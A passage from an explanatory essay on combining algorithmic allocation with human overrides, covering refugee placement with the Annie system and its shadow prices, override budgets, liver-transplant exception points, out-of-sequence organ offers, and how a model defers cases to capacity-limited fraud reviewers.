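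The revised forecast still implied fewer refugees than eventually came, but it was much closer than the old one. The simulation changed only the forecast, but the government also told agencies to reduce their capacities, which makes the full effect of the revision harder to estimate. A revision in 2018 helped very little, because the government still expected about twice as many refugees as arrived.

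HIAS's staff could have corrected the 2017 forecast earlier. They expected conditions to worsen right after the November 2016 election, and by January they knew of concrete plans for large cuts, but the official capacities didn't change until March. Ahani and colleagues therefore added a screen to Annie where staff can enter their own estimate of total arrivals. Nobody has tested how accurate these estimates would be, so the two-point gain in 2017 is only a rough guide to their value.

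Correcting a wrong forecast can change the recommendations for many families, whereas an override changes the placement of only one. Suppose an officer learns that arrivals will be much lower than planned, and the new forecast reduces the price of the family's places to 0.05 in M and zero in N. The adjusted scores become 0.45 and 0.40, so Annie recommends M without an override. Annie also recalculates its recommendations for every other family in the batch and every family that comes later. An officer who left the forecast alone would have to make the same correction one family at a time, and the colours would wrongly show a loss each time.

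The officer can enter facts about one family in the same way. If the officer raises the family's score in M to 0.80, the solver can search for the best matching given the new score, perhaps moving a third family to make room. Annie lets staff change all the parameters of the matching problem. For example, they might correct a case's expected year of arrival, or raise an affiliate's capacity late in the year if they expect the government to agree.

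The disadvantage of using an input is that a mistaken forecast changes the estimated value of every place, while a mistaken override affects only one family and whoever loses a place because of it. When Ahani and colleagues simulated years with more or fewer refugees than planned, results worsened in both cases, and faster when there were more. Letting the simulated number of arrivals vary made the algorithm somewhat more robust, but led to some loss of employment in years when the forecast was right. It therefore makes sense to enter information as an input when staff are confident of it and it affects many cases, and to keep overrides for reasons that are hard to express as a number.

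### Large overrides and missing values

A shadow price measures the loss from a small change. If an officer moves five families into M in one afternoon, each move may appear to cause a loss of 0.15, but the later moves take places that are worth increasingly more to the people still to come. The software can allow for this by solving the linear program again after each large change, which takes only seconds, but the published version calculates one set of shadow prices for a whole batch.

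Some prices are also much more sensitive than others to the number of arrivals. In 2016, one affiliate had unusually many refugees who could go nowhere else, enough to fill 82 percent of its capacity. Such refugees usually have family in the area, so the agency has to place them nearby. The price of a place there was low while they all fitted, but in simulations with many more arrivals they no longer did, and the price rose steeply to become the highest of all. An officer who trusted the low price could fill places that these refugees would soon need.

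Annie's prices also count only employment, though a placement may matter for other reasons, such as medical treatment, housing or schools. Some cases, including unaccompanied minors, have an employment score of zero everywhere. Their adjusted score is then minus the price, so the formula favors the location where places are least useful to other people, regardless of whether the town has a good school.

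The price is still useful to an officer who wants to override the recommendation on such grounds, because it shows how much employment would be lost. If M has a hospital that the family needs, the officer can ask whether access to it is worth an expected 0.15 jobs. But the price may be too low. If later arrivals will need the same hospital, they lose more than employment when the family takes a place in M, and the price of 0.30 doesn't include that extra loss.

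Some of these concerns are now part of government policy. A Federal Register notice (2025) on a project to assess states' readiness to receive refugees says that placement decisions should take account of housing, workforce and social service capacity. A system can handle each of these by adding a capacity constraint, which creates another shadow price, or a term in the score.

### Adding the waiting line to the price

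One such addition deals with the workload of local offices. New arrivals need a caseworker's help with things like enrolling children in school and finding work. Ten families arriving in the same week can overwhelm a town's office, even if the town has plenty of places left for the year. For *Dynamic Matching with Post-allocation Service and its Application to Refugee Resettlement*, Bansak, Lee and colleagues (2024) worked with a large American resettlement agency. Its placement officers often tried to balance workloads across local offices, but not systematically.

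Their algorithm includes the backlog in the adjusted score. Let $b_r$ be the number of cases waiting for service at location $r$, and let $\eta$ be the penalty for each of them. For a case that uses one place, the score is

$$u_{ir}-p_r-\eta\,b_r.$$

Suppose that 20 cases are waiting in N and 2 in M, and that the penalty is 0.01 per waiting case. The adjusted score from the earlier example falls from 0.35 to 0.15 in N and from 0.20 to 0.18 in M, so M is now the better choice. An officer who moved the family to M to relieve the office in N would have been right, even though Annie's colours would have shown a loss.

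Bansak and colleagues also calculate the value of a place differently. They argue that using past years' data to simulate arrivals is unreliable because the mix of refugees changes. For instance, the share of cases tied to one affiliate rose by 55 percent between 2014 and 2015. An agency that relied on the 2014 data would have underestimated how many places it had to keep for those cases.

Their algorithm instead learns the prices during the year. In methods of this kind, a location's price rises when it fills faster than its annual capacity allows and falls when it fills more slowly. They prove that the average loss per case, compared with perfect hindsight, shrinks towards zero as the number of arrivals grows, if arrivals follow a stable pattern within the year and the congestion penalty isn't too large. For agencies without reliable backlog data, they offer a second version that ignores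 the backlog when placing cases but still keeps it under control in many settings.

On the agency's real arrivals, the algorithm achieved higher predicted employment and a lower average backlog than the agency's own placements. It also did better overall than a method that simulates arrivals from the previous year's data. These results again rely on predicted employment, so they don't measure any benefit from staff's private knowledge.

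Ahani and colleagues had less trouble with old data. Their results were no worse when they drew simulated arrivals from the previous one and a half to three years of data instead of the previous six months. In their data, changes in who arrived had little effect on which affiliates were most valuable. The two findings are compatible if old data give reasonable prices for most locations but poor ones where many refugees have ties, as at the affiliate whose price rose steeply.

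### Training the predictions and prices together

Annie predicts employment and then calculates prices from the predictions. Ordinary training penalises all prediction errors, even those that wouldn't change where anyone goes. In *Differentiating Through Dual Prices*, Haghi, Salmani and colleagues (2026) instead train the predictions to improve the final allocation.

This is difficult because a rule that always picks the highest adjusted score changes abruptly. A slight change in a prediction either has no effect or sends someone to a different resource. Haghi and colleagues replace the rule during training with a smooth version, in which the probability of giving person $i$ resource $r$ is

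$$\frac{e^{(u_{ir}-p_r)/\tau}}{\sum_q e^{(u_{iq}-p_q)/\tau}}.$$

A small $\tau$ gives nearly all the probability to the option with the highest adjusted score, while a larger $\tau$ spreads it among options with similar scores. The training program can then calculate how a small change in the model would alter the predictions, how the new predictions would alter the prices, and how both would alter the allocation's estimated benefit. It adjusts the model to raise that benefit.

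Haghi and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on six datasets. They simulated 1,000 people arriving one at a time, who joined a queue if their assigned resource had run out. In the table, use above 100 percent means that a method assigned more people to the busiest resource than it could serve. The wait is in units of the average time between arrivals.

| Data | Use of capacity, ordinary | Use of capacity, joint | Wait, ordinary | Wait, joint | Change in benefit with joint training |
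|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, ten options | 116% | 99% | 39.5 | 20.0 | +72% |
| Synthetic, many close cases | 105% | 60% | 13.5 | 1.3 | +11% |
| Census data with invented outcomes | 105% | 99% | 28.9 | 21.3 | −15% |
| Diabetes patients | 102% | 95% | 15.6 | 5.5 | +5% |
| HIV drug trial | 99% | 98% | 13.8 | 9.1 | −1% |
| Online advertising | 90% | 92% | 3.5 | 3.5 | +16% |

Joint training kept the busiest resource within capacity on all six datasets, while ordinary training overloaded it on four. The benefits in the last column don't account for losses from waiting. On the census data, joint training did better overall if each period of waiting lost at least 4.2 percent of the average benefit of treatment. The 16 percent gain on the advertising data is tiny in absolute terms because the benefits there are close to zero.

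In the second row's dataset, 30 percent of people would benefit from treatment, but there is room for only 25 percent. Many people are near the cutoff, so small prediction errors push too many of them over it. Joint training avoided this and chose recipients better, but it left 40 percent of the capacity unused. An agency with people in need might not accept that.

Joint training could also make an override display harder to use. Haghi and colleagues found that ordinary training predicted the true outcomes more accurately than joint training. The jointly trained scores are good for ranking options after subtracting prices, but a score of 0.50 may no longer mean that half a job is expected. An officer who knows that a family's chances in M are 0.80 would then have no reliable score to compare with that figure. An agency that wants officers to weigh their own knowledge against a price could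 display a separate, accurate prediction. None of these experiments included human overrides or data on refugees.

### Annie after the changes in American resettlement

No public source seems to confirm that HIAS still used Annie in 2026, and the US refugee resettlement system has changed a great deal. In February 2025 the State Department ended its placement agreements with all ten national resettlement agencies, according to Documented's *U.S. Dept. of State Ends Historical Agreement with Resettlement Agencies* (2025). HIAS dismissed or furloughed hundreds of employees, as eJewishPhilanthropy's *HIAS cuts hundreds of staff, closes multiple international offices* reports. In March 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the government must reinstate agreements for services to recently arrived refugees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Fund US Refugee Resettlement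 Groups* (2026).

By then the Office of Refugee Resettlement, in the health department, had taken over. It has coordinated placement with the states and the former resettlement agencies since January 2026, according to Switchboard's *Understanding the Program of Initial Resettlement* (2026). In July the office issued a call, *Placement and Coordination Program* (2026), inviting organisations from outside the programme to apply for placement work.

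HIAS still resettles people, and received 3,729 refugees and holders of special immigrant visas in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *When the System Shifts* (2026). It worked with 29 affiliates. Its description of this work doesn't mention Annie. Neither does the Federal Register's *Announcement of the Intent To Award an Unsolicited Cooperative Agreement* (2026), which describes IRIS, a system that seven agencies use for case placement and reporting. An agency could use both systems, so HIAS may still be using Annie.

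Annie's predictions and forecasts will have needed a lot of correction if HIAS still uses it. Walker (2026) reports in *Almost every refugee Trump admitted in 2026 came from one country* that the United States admitted 16,292 refugees in the 2026 fiscal year, all but five of them from South Africa. Annie simulates arrivals from recent cases, so its simulations would reflect this within six months. But the employment model in the published tests was trained on data about refugees whom HIAS placed between 2011 and 2019, and it might predict badly for such a different group. The government also raised its admissions cap from 7,500 to 17,500 in the middle of the year. An algorithm that had planned for the original number would have undervalued places for months, and officers would have seen green for placements that left later arrivals worse off.

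## How should a limited number of exceptions be used?

Annie's prices show an officer how much worse off an override would leave other people. An officer who can make only a few overrides also has to consider that one used for this family won't be available for a later family that may need it more.

Pokharel and colleagues model a caseworker who has $K$ overrides to use over $T$ periods. In each period, two households compete for one place. The default rule gives it to the more vulnerable household, but the other may benefit more. The gain from an override is the difference between the two benefits, so it already accounts for the displaced household's loss. If the more vulnerable household also benefits more, an override gains nothing. This happens half the time when vulnerability and benefit are unrelated.

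### The value of waiting

The caseworker knows the gain in the current period but not the gains to come. Let $\Delta$ be the current gain, or zero if the default choice is already the better one. Let $G(n,k)$ be the total gain the caseworker can expect from $k$ overrides with $n$ periods left. The caseworker can keep all $k$ overrides for the remaining periods, or collect $\Delta$ now and go on with $k-1$:

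$$G(n,k)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{G(n-1,k),\ \Delta+G(n-1,k-1)\}\big].$$

$G$ is zero when no periods or no overrides are left. It is better to override when

$$\Delta > G(n-1,k)-G(n-1,k-1).$$

The right-hand side is what one more override would be worth in the remaining periods. It is the shadow price of an override.

In a simple example, a caseworker has one override to use over two periods. In each period, overriding gains nothing half the time, and otherwise the gain follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so small gains are more common than large ones. In the last period the caseworker should override for any gain, so saving the override until then is worth an average of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The caseworker should therefore override in the first period only if the gain exceeds 0.5. When there is a gain, it exceeds 0.5 with probability $e^{-0.5}$, or 61 percent, so the caseworker overrides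 in the first period about 30 percent of the time. This policy gains 0.80 on average, while overriding at the first opportunity gains 0.75.

The same calculation gives the thresholds for other situations.

| Periods left | Overrides left | Threshold | Chance of overriding now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 41% |

The threshold is higher when more periods remain and lower when the caseworker has more overrides left. A caseworker with as many overrides as periods left can't run out, so the threshold is zero.

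This policy maximises the total, but it can be hard to defend to the people affected. With two periods and one override, in the first period the caseworker refuses a household that would gain 0.4, then accepts an identical household in the second. An agency that issues a year's overrides in January should expect generous decisions in December if any overrides are left. Issuing them gradually through the year would probably make decisions more consistent.

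### Why the shape of the gains matters

The 30 percent in the example doesn't depend on how large the gains are. If every gain were ten times as large, an override kept for the last period would also be worth ten times as much. The threshold would rise to 5, and the same share of gains would exceed it. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and overrides, as long as gains in different periods are independent. Adding the same amount to every household's benefit doesn't change the share either, because the amount cancels out of the difference.

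A caseworker who exaggerates every gain by the same factor, including gains expected later, therefore makes the same decisions as an accurate one. But someone who exaggerates only the needs of the household they are currently seeing will use up the overrides too soon.

The shape of the distribution does matter. Suppose nine out of ten gains are 0.2 and the tenth is 8.2. The average gain is still 1 and the threshold is still 0.5, but only the rare large gain exceeds it. The chance of overriding in the first period falls from 30 to 5 percent. Pokharel and colleagues found the same difference in simulations with 20 periods and five overrides. The best policy used most of its overrides in the final periods when a few gains were enormous, but spread them almost evenly when gains were more alike.

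An agency setting a budget therefore needs to know how much the benefits of overrides vary. If an occasional override prevents a disaster, such as a family returning to a violent home, caseworkers should refuse many requests with moderate merit. If most overrides do a similar amount of good, they have little reason to refuse such requests.

The model assumes that the caseworker can measure the current gain exactly and knows the distribution of future gains. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that a caseworker with uncertain information could compare the expected gain with the threshold, but they leave the proof to later work.

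### Overrides in St. Louis

To see whether real caseworkers behave this way, Pokharel and colleagues studied homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer. They had no quota of overrides and no written rule to override, so the researchers inferred a rule by training a short decision tree to predict placements from 34 facts about each household. They counted the 21.3 percent of placements that differed from the tree's predictions as overrides.

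An upgrade puts a household in transitional housing when the tree predicts shelter, and rationing does the reverse. The table shows how the odds of each changed when the number of households that left a service in the previous week was one standard deviation higher than usual.

| Openings in the previous week | Odds of an upgrade | Odds of rationing |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 more in transitional housing | +10% | −19% |
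| 5.7 more in emergency shelter | −16% | +16% |

The 10 percent increase in upgrades is only marginally significant, while the other three results are clearer. The overall override rate hardly changed with openings of either kind, but caseworkers shifted their overrides towards the service that had room.

This fits the model, in which an opening makes an override easier, but a simpler explanation is that the tree has no information about openings. If transitional housing is full, a household that the tree assigns to it has to go to a shelter, and the data record this as rationing even though the caseworker had no choice. Comparing households with the same prediction doesn't remove this problem, though Pokharel and colleagues argue that it shows the effect isn't merely mechanical. They acknowledge that the result can't distinguish their model from the general idea that discretion responds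 to scarcity.

Overrides also clustered in time. The odds of an override were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 24 percent lower at weekends. They were highest in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, and were 30 percent lower in November and 41 percent lower in December.

Pokharel and colleagues compare this to the early use of overrides that their model predicts when gains are similar in size, but the resemblance is weak. If caseworkers were using up a yearly budget, overrides should keep falling until September, but by February the odds of an override were only 7 percent below October's, a difference that could be chance. The Monday and October peaks also come mostly from rationing, which saves a place in transitional housing. Upgrades, which count against the budget in the model, did not differ significantly by day or month. The model also predicts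 only slightly more overrides early on. In the most front-loaded of the two-period examples, the caseworker overrides 34.5 percent of the time in the first period and about 33 percent in the second.

Staffing could explain the pattern just as well. Fewer people work at weekends, so difficult cases may wait until Monday. Pokharel and colleagues mention this possibility and treat the calendar results as descriptive.

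Because the researchers inferred the rule, some of the measured overrides are probably errors in the tree. A more flexible model trained on the same facts reduced the measured override rate to 18.8 percent. Errors that vary with the mix of cases could create false associations, for example if the households who arrive on Mondays are harder to predict, while random errors would only make real associations look weaker. The main results barely changed when the researchers used simpler or more complex trees, but no record shows how many of the overrides were real.

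Pokharel and colleagues compared the households that caseworkers upgraded with 1,000 random groups of the same size that the tree had also assigned to shelter. The upgraded households had larger estimated gains than nearly all of the random groups and were less vulnerable than all of them. Caseworkers seem to have used upgrades much as the model assumes, for households that would benefit more but were in less need.

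### Exception points for liver patients

The American system for allocating livers has written rules for exceptions and a record of each request. The transplant network, OPTN, ranks patients aged 12 or over by their MELD score, which uses laboratory tests to estimate how likely they are to die soon without a transplant. Younger children have a similar score called PELD. The tests can miss some dangers, such as a liver tumour growing too large for a transplant to help. In these cases, the hospital can request an exception score, which replaces the laboratory score in the ranking.

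An exception moves a patient up the liver waiting list, and everybody the patient passes has to wait longer. The effect is spread across all of them, whereas an override in refugee placement might take a place from one identifiable person. When exceptions are common, they raise the score that other patients need to get a transplant.

Suppose an area has ten livers for 20 patients, whose laboratory scores range from 15 to 34, with one patient at each score. The livers go to the patients with scores of 25 or more. Now suppose the five patients with the lowest scores receive exception scores of 30. They and the five patients whose laboratory scores are 30 or more receive all the livers. A patient now needs a score of 30, and the five patients with scores from 25 to 29 go without. Hospitals also have a reason to request scores above 30 for their next patients.

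Until 2019, a review board in each of 11 regions decided on exceptions. Most regions had adopted their own criteria, OPTN (2017) explained when it proposed a national board. Exception scores also rose at regular intervals while a patient waited, which the network called an elevator schedule. In an area with many exceptions, patients without one had to get sicker for their scores to keep up.

The National Liver Review Board replaced the regional boards on May 14, 2019, according to OPTN (2022). The new board ended the elevator schedule and tied exception scores to the median score at transplant. Many patients now receive a score that is a fixed number of points, such as three, below this median.

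In the example, the ten recipients without exceptions have a median score of 29.5, so an exception would be worth 26.5.

| | Score needed | Patients who lose a liver |
|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | 25 | 0 |
| Five exceptions at 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Five exceptions at 26.5 | 26.5 | 2 |

With exceptions at 26.5, the eight patients with laboratory scores of 27 or more still get livers, and two of the five exception patients get the remaining two. The median score of the recipients is still 29.5, so the next exceptions will also be set at 26.5 and scores won't keep rising.

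This limits whom exceptions can displace, but not how many exceptions can be granted. However many patients in the example receive a score of 26.5, nobody with a laboratory score of 27 or more loses a liver to them. A quota would limit how many people could be displaced, but not how sick they might be.

The index makes exception scores less clear because the network calculates a separate median for each donor hospital. OPTN explains in *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026) that a patient's exception score therefore varies from one liver to the next, and nobody knows it until the network runs the match for a particular donor. The latest hospital medians took effect on March 25, 2026. The index for PELD scores is simpler, a national median of 31.

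Exceptions have been especially common among children. *The Accuracy of Nonstandardized MELD/PELD Score Exceptions* followed 2,026 paediatric candidates, of whom 58.3 percent received an exception before leaving the waiting list. Children ranked by their laboratory scores were almost nine times as likely to die before a transplant as children who had the same score through an exception. Scores that included exceptions also ranked children's risk of death less accurately. They put a randomly chosen pair of children in the right order 76 percent of the time, compared with about 84 percent for laboratory scores.

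An exception may be meant to prevent harms other than death on the waiting list, so children in a group with a lower death rate may still deserve one. But two groups with such different risks seem unlikely to be equally urgent. The share of children with an active exception at transplant fell significantly after the national board began work.

The network has also turned many common exceptions into rules. UNOS, which long ran the network, explains that for some conditions, every patient who meets the criteria gets the same standard score. *18 Month Impact of the National Liver Review Board* reports that the share of requests approved automatically rose from 23 percent before the national board to 51 percent afterwards. The board may not account for the whole increase, because the later period began in February 2020, when the network also changed the areas over which it distributes livers.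 Under a policy that took effect on December 10, 2025, patients with any of nine diagnoses can qualify for automatic approval, according to UPMC (2026). The board reviews the other requests.

If thousands of patients have the same reason for an exception, that reason belongs in the ranking, where the network can set its weight once and measure the effect on everyone else. Reviewers then have more time for patients whose circumstances are unusual.

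Individual exceptions are rare in British kidney allocation. Brown (2025) reports that the national scheme had given priority to only nine patients in the year up to October, approving each case individually. Five of them had previously donated a kidney. Other cases corrected mistakes, such as a missing dialysis start date that had reduced a patient's credited waiting time. So few exceptions hardly change other patients' waits.

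### Organs offered out of sequence

American organ procurement organisations have made exceptions with far fewer restrictions. They can skip patients on the match run, the ranked list for each organ, by entering a code, and no board reviews the decision beforehand. Under Pokharel and colleagues' model, someone with unlimited overrides should use one whenever there is any gain. If a procurement organisation is unaffected by the harm to the patients it skips, it may skip them for a small gain in speed or convenience.

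In 2024, procurement organisations passed over patients in 19 percent of transplants from deceased donors, about six times the rate a few years earlier, according to *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* in Becker's Hospital Review. GAO, the congressional audit office, counts 41,119 deceased-donor transplants that year, so patients were passed over in roughly 7,800. For kidneys, a cohort study found a share of 22.6 percent, or 4,595 transplants, according to ConsultantLive's *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*

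Lin, Lee and Saghafian found that the rate for livers ranged from 3.5 percent at one procurement organisation to 40.2 percent at another, ConsultantLive reports. Fifteen of the 57 organisations accounted for half of all cases. Differences in the quality of donated livers seem unlikely to explain such a wide range.

### The case for skipping patients

The argument for leaving the sequence is that organs don't last. Neergaard (2026) reports in *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* that about one in five donated organs goes unused, usually because nobody found a recipient in time. Ashlagi and Roth point out in *Out of Sequence Offers* that hospitals take time to consider each offer while the organ deteriorates. Efficiency sometimes requires leaving the sequence to improve the chance of reaching a patient who will accept the organ while it is still usable.

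Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the next ten hospitals on the list has a 5 percent chance of accepting a certain kidney, and a hospital much further down has an 80 percent chance. If there is time for only ten offers, the chance that a hospital accepts the kidney is about 40 percent when the offers follow the list. Going straight to the more willing hospital roughly doubles the chance that somebody will benefit.

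But the organisation could also make five offers in order before turning to that hospital. If the delay does no harm, the chance of placing the kidney is

$$0.23+0.77\times 0.80=0.85,$$

which is better than skipping everyone immediately. If the delay lowers the willing hospital's chance of accepting from 80 to 60 percent, the total is 0.69, and it would have been better to skip at once. The decision depends on how quickly delay reduces the chance of acceptance. Skipping also has a cost that the 80 percent doesn't include, because patients at the first five hospitals lose a combined 23 percent chance of getting the kidney.

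The evidence suggests that many organisations have skipped patients before they needed to. The cohort study looked at donors with one kidney placed in sequence and the other out of sequence. The median switch away from the list came at the 393rd patient in 2020, but at the 28th by 2024 (HCPLive, 2026). The median number of hospitals that had received an offer fell much less, from 14 to 10. Since many patients on a list are at the same hospitals, the fall from 393 to 28 probably exaggerates how much organisations reduced their effort.

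In 50.5 percent of cases, the donor's other kidney had gone to a patient in the normal order. The investigators argue that this is evidence against the explanation that these kidneys were poor, because two kidneys from one donor should be similar in quality. One kidney can have a problem that the other lacks, such as extra arteries that complicate surgery, but it would be surprising if such problems explained half of the cases.

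### Who is passed over

Whether skipping saves organs is unsettled. HRSA points to the rise in unused organs as the practice has spread, but AOPO, the procurement organisations' association, explains that rise differently. It says the government has pushed its members to recover organs from more medically complex donors, and that hospitals turned down 11,342 recovered organs in a single year. A convincing test would compare organs offered out of sequence with similar organs offered in sequence, including those that nobody accepted.

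The loss to patients is clearer, although hard to measure for any one person. A patient loses nothing if their hospital would have refused the organ, but otherwise may lose a transplant without ever learning of it. Hospitals differ greatly in what they accept. Syed Ali Husain, a transplant researcher whom Neergaard interviewed, says the speed at which patients receive a kidney varies 16-fold between hospitals. One reason is that some surgeons have more experience with difficult kidneys.

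Out-of-sequence offers favour patients at hospitals known for accepting organs. Lin, Lee and Saghafian found that certain hospitals consistently received livers from far away through such offers. Steering organs to willing hospitals may well reduce waste, but it makes a patient's chances depend more on which hospital they choose. Neergaard reports that most patients don't know what to ask when choosing.

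### The rules in 2026

On February 21, 2025, the health department ordered the network to deal with the problem, asking for clearer allocation policies and a plan to bring members into compliance (OPTN, 2025). In June the network widened its definition of out-of-order allocation. Previously, an organ counted only if it was offered, accepted and transplanted out of order, but now any one of these is enough (OPTN, 2025). The old definition missed organs that were offered out of order but never transplanted, and those cases are needed to judge whether skipping prevents waste.

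In August 2025 the department opened a public dashboard that shows possible out-of-sequence allocations by organisation and period (HRSA, *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool*). The chair of the network's working group on the problem wrote that the reasons for such transplants should be "rare and justified" (OPTN, 2025).

Procurement organisations must now follow the match run unless they have an approved variance, which is permission to test a different procedure. HRSA lists no approved variances for placing organs faster. A federal rule lets transplant hospitals, but no one else, give an organ to someone other than the patient who accepted it if the organ would otherwise be wasted.

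The network can still approve new variances until December 31, 2026, because its board voted 29 to 2 in September 2025 to extend the policy that permits them (OPTN, 2025). Each protocol has to state which organs and patients qualify, when it applies, and what the procurement organisations and hospitals must do. It becomes public and expires after six months unless the network's executive committee amends it. This resembles a budget more than the old codes did, since the network has to set the conditions for skipping in advance.

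Writing good conditions is difficult. An earlier proposal would have classed any kidney as hard to place if it had been on ice without a blood supply for more than six hours when a hospital accepted it. According to OPTN (2025), reviewers objected that the network's records can't establish how long a kidney had been cold when an organisation first offered it out of sequence. So an auditor couldn't check the condition. The condition might also reward delay, because an organisation could make any kidney qualify by acting slowly.

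OPTN (2026) summarises new ideas that the working group presented to the board in January 2026. Kidneys that met set criteria would enter a faster pathway with time limits on decisions. Several hospitals could evaluate a kidney at the same time, and it would still go to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepted. In the earlier example, suppose the first ten hospitals evaluated the kidney simultaneously, in the time that one offer takes now. There would be a 40 percent chance that one of them accepted it. If none did, the willing hospital would still have its 80 percent chance, for a total of 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.88. This is better than skipping everyone and passes over nobody who would have accepted. However, surgeons would spend time evaluating many kidneys that go to someone else's patient.

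Audits also depend on accurate records. In a December letter, HRSA (2025) described "open offers", in which a hospital accepts an organ for one patient but gives it to a backup patient. The procurement organisation then typically changes the first patient's recorded "yes" to a "no". An auditor will later see a refusal and an ordinary offer to the next patient, with no sign that the hospital made an exception.

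The working group has proposed a stricter definition of an offer, which would have to be electronic, time-stamped and tied to a particular donor and patient. A sample compliance report from OPTN covers how early each organisation leaves the sequence, how many hospitals have received an offer by then, which hospitals benefit, and how many organs go unused. These are the right things to measure together, because a low rate of skipping is not a success if more organs go unused, and a high rate is more suspicious when the same few hospitals keep receiving the organs.

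Frequent exceptions can also point to a fault in the default rule. After the network introduced a new way of ranking lung patients in 2023, out-of-sequence lung allocations increased. The network responded by proposing changes to the ranking policy itself and took public comments on them until July 3, 2026, according to HRSA (2026).

By April 2026, early data showed fewer out-of-sequence allocations than in 2025, and the working group's chair took this as a sign that closer oversight was changing behaviour. The minutes in OPTN (2026) give no figures and don't show whether more or fewer organs went unused as a result. Parts of the reform were still in development or on hold. According to the agenda in OPTN (2026), the board discussed the new definition of an offer in August to prepare for a vote on sending it out for public comment in September.

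## What if the human reviewers are the scarce resource?

Handling an exception takes somebody's time. While a fraud analyst examines one purchase, other purchases wait, and the bank may have to let some of them through without a review. The purchases compete only because they need the same analyst.

Suppose two analysts have time for one case each. The table gives the chance that each of them would decide each case correctly.

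| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Analyst 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Analyst 1 is better at both cases but has time for only one. If the system assigns A first and sends it to analyst 1, B goes to analyst 2, and the expected number of correct decisions is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Assigning the cases jointly sends A to analyst 2 and B to analyst 1, which raises the expected number to 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. Joint assignment does better because using analyst 1 instead of analyst 2 raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.30 on B but only 0.05 on A.

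### Assigning a batch of cases

This is the assignment problem again, with analysts in place of towns. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, solve it for one batch of cases at a time, such as a day's fraud alerts. Let $p_{ia}$ be the estimated chance that decision-maker $a$ gets case $i$ right, where $a$ can be the model or any of the analysts. Let $H_a$ be the number of cases that analyst $a$ can take in the batch. The problem is then

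$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_i\sum_a p_{ia}\,x_{ia}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a x_{ia}=1 \quad\text{for every case } i,\\
& \sum_i x_{ia}\le H_a \quad\text{for every analyst } a,\\
& x_{ia}\in\{0,1\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The system applies the workload limits only when it assigns the batch, so a manager can change them every morning without retraining anything. A team could instead try to control workloads by adjusting the fixed penalty for asking each expert, but Alves and colleagues point out that this doesn't work well when people have different schedules and days off.

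Estimating $p_{ia}$ is the difficult part. Earlier methods for several experts assumed that every expert had decided every past case, which would be very expensive. Alves and colleagues train a single model on past cases that were each decided by only one analyst, with the analyst's identity as an input. The model can therefore learn both what analysts have in common and how they differ.

They tested the method on applications to open bank accounts. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided these among a classifier and nine synthetic analysts. The researchers generated each analyst's decisions by changing the true answer with a probability that depended on the application, so each analyst had particular strengths and weaknesses.

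The table shows the weighted total of errors per 100 flagged applications, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a false alarm as 0.057. The one-at-a-time method sends each application to whoever has the highest estimated chance of being right, or to the next best if that person has no capacity left. This is how the two analysts ended up with 1.55.

| Method | Flagging 5% of honest applicants | Flagging 15% |
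|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone flagged | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| One at a time | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Joint assignment | 3.40 | 3.19 |

When more applications were flagged, choosing the best available analyst for each case was no better than choosing at random, but joint assignment still reduced the cost. Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4 percent across six scenarios with different costs and numbers of alerts.

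Joint assignment may not account for all of the gain, because the one-at-a-time method also differed in estimating each analyst's accuracy with a separate model. Running both assignment procedures on the same estimates would show how much of the gain comes from planning the batch as a whole. The quality of the estimates also matters. When false alarms carried the smallest penalty, the model ranked the analysts' chances of being right less accurately than random guessing would have. In one of the two scenarios with that penalty, joint assignment beat random assignment in only 56 percent of the tests.

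The method can also make good analysts look bad. If it sends the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, that analyst's error rate may rise above a colleague's. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide better data for retraining.

### Why a fixed threshold fails

A batch has to be complete before the system can assign it. Many services can't wait that long, so they handle each case as it arrives, often by sending a person every case where the model's confidence is below a fixed threshold.

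Suppose the reviewers can handle 20 cases an hour, and the system uses a fixed threshold that sends them a fifth of all cases. In a quiet hour with 60 arrivals, they receive 12 cases and have time for eight more. In a busy hour with 150 arrivals, they receive 30 and can't get to ten of them. After six busy hours, 60 cases are waiting, and a new one waits three hours. To use the reviewers fully without creating a backlog, the system would have to send them a third of the cases in the quiet hour and about 13 percent in the busy one.

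The cost of a review therefore depends on the queue. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a service where a case joins the queue or the algorithm decides it immediately. Let $V(q)$ be the expected future cost with $q$ cases in the queue, $c_h$ the direct cost of a review, and $c_{\text{auto}}$ the expected cost of the algorithm's errors on this case. It is better to send the case to a person when

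$$c_{\text{auto}} > c_h + V(q+1)-V(q).$$

The difference $V(q+1)-V(q)$ is the shadow price of the reviewers' time. It replaces the constant penalty for asking in the single-case rule. Wang and Rachev prove that as the backlog grows, a case must be riskier to justify a review.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies a similar queue and allows a concrete calculation. In its main experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each query in the queue costs 0.03 per round. The experts finish a query in 35 percent of rounds, so each query ahead of a new one adds about 0.03/0.35 = 0.086 to the cost of waiting. For the last query of the session, with $b$ queries already waiting, the full price of a review is

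$$0.25+\frac{0.03\,(b+0.65)}{0.35}.$$

The 0.65 is the chance that the experts don't finish a query before the next round.

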